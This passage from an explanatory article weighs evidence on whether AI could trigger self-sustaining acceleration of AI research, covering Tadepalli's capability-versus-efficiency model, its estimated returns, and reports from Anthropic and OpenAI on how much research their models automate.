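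Both numbers could easily be wrong. Employees reported the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In METR's survey of technical workers, the reported gains were 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4 percent per point. Faster work by people also raises research effort less than it seems to, because research effort depends on compute too.

The threshold depends on r. If Ho is right that efficiency improves tenfold a year, and research inputs still only triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the reported 9 percent. But if AI has recently added a lot of research effort that the calculation leaves out, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

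An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If Claude had added nothing over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight, the recent figure would be 19 percent per point, already above 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also warn that an acceleration could be brief. Suppose a training run has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needs any computing power, the whole run still needs half as much as before, and progress stalls until AI improves the other step. AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini's training was limited in a similar way, because it sped up one small part of it. AI might also get much better at tasks that computers can check, such as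 tuning code, but not at most other work.

### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that treating AI capability as one number leads to the strange conclusion that enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much of that work a given number of chips can do.

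To speed up research greatly, AI needs both broad ability and ample computing power. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how easily one task can make up for another, an AI that can do half of all research tasks speeds up research at most sixfold, even if it does them instantly and for free, because people still have to do the other half. If an AI can do every task but the available chips supply only as much work as the human staff, the pace of research can at most double.

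Progress in capability and progress in efficiency each have their own returns to research, and an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. Tadepalli measures capability using METR's time horizon and data on how long METR's test tasks take people. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. For efficiency, he combines four published estimates of how fast the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls.

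| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

The 49 percent is the share of 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs that meet both conditions. Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two is more reliable because it held in 80 percent of the combinations.

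Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which efficiency improves, and the four estimates of that rate differ widely. One uses the falling price of running models with public parameters, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and would give returns of about 1.4. Another counts only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, and would give about 0.1. So whether progress depends on larger training runs, the question that made Ho more sceptical, also strongly affects the estimated returns.

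The model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it can't be used to determine whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion. It also assumes that people always do some of the tasks. If AI took over all of them, only the condition on efficiency would matter, the one whose central estimate is barely above 1.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of how much research AI does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Tadepalli explains that the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and did not publish the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check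 the result. Claude does this work under human supervision.

AI can do this large a share of the tasks while speeding up research only modestly. If AI did 26 percent of the tasks at no cost and gave no help with the rest, research in Tadepalli's model would go at most 2.2 times as fast. Claude does help with the rest, so this limit is only a rough guide. Anthropic's system card from the same month reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

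The measures closest to programming show the largest gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, but there had been no lasting doubling in the pace of progress. Bottlenecks would produce this pattern, since extra code helps little when researchers are waiting for experiments. Inflated measures would also produce it, because an AI can write more lines than a task needs and people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them.

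In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

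The remaining human work includes deciding what to try, and AI is improving at that too. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. These comparisons cover single decisions, so they don't show whether a model could choose a good research programme and keep it going for months. A model would have to do that before the returns to research alone determined the pace of progress.
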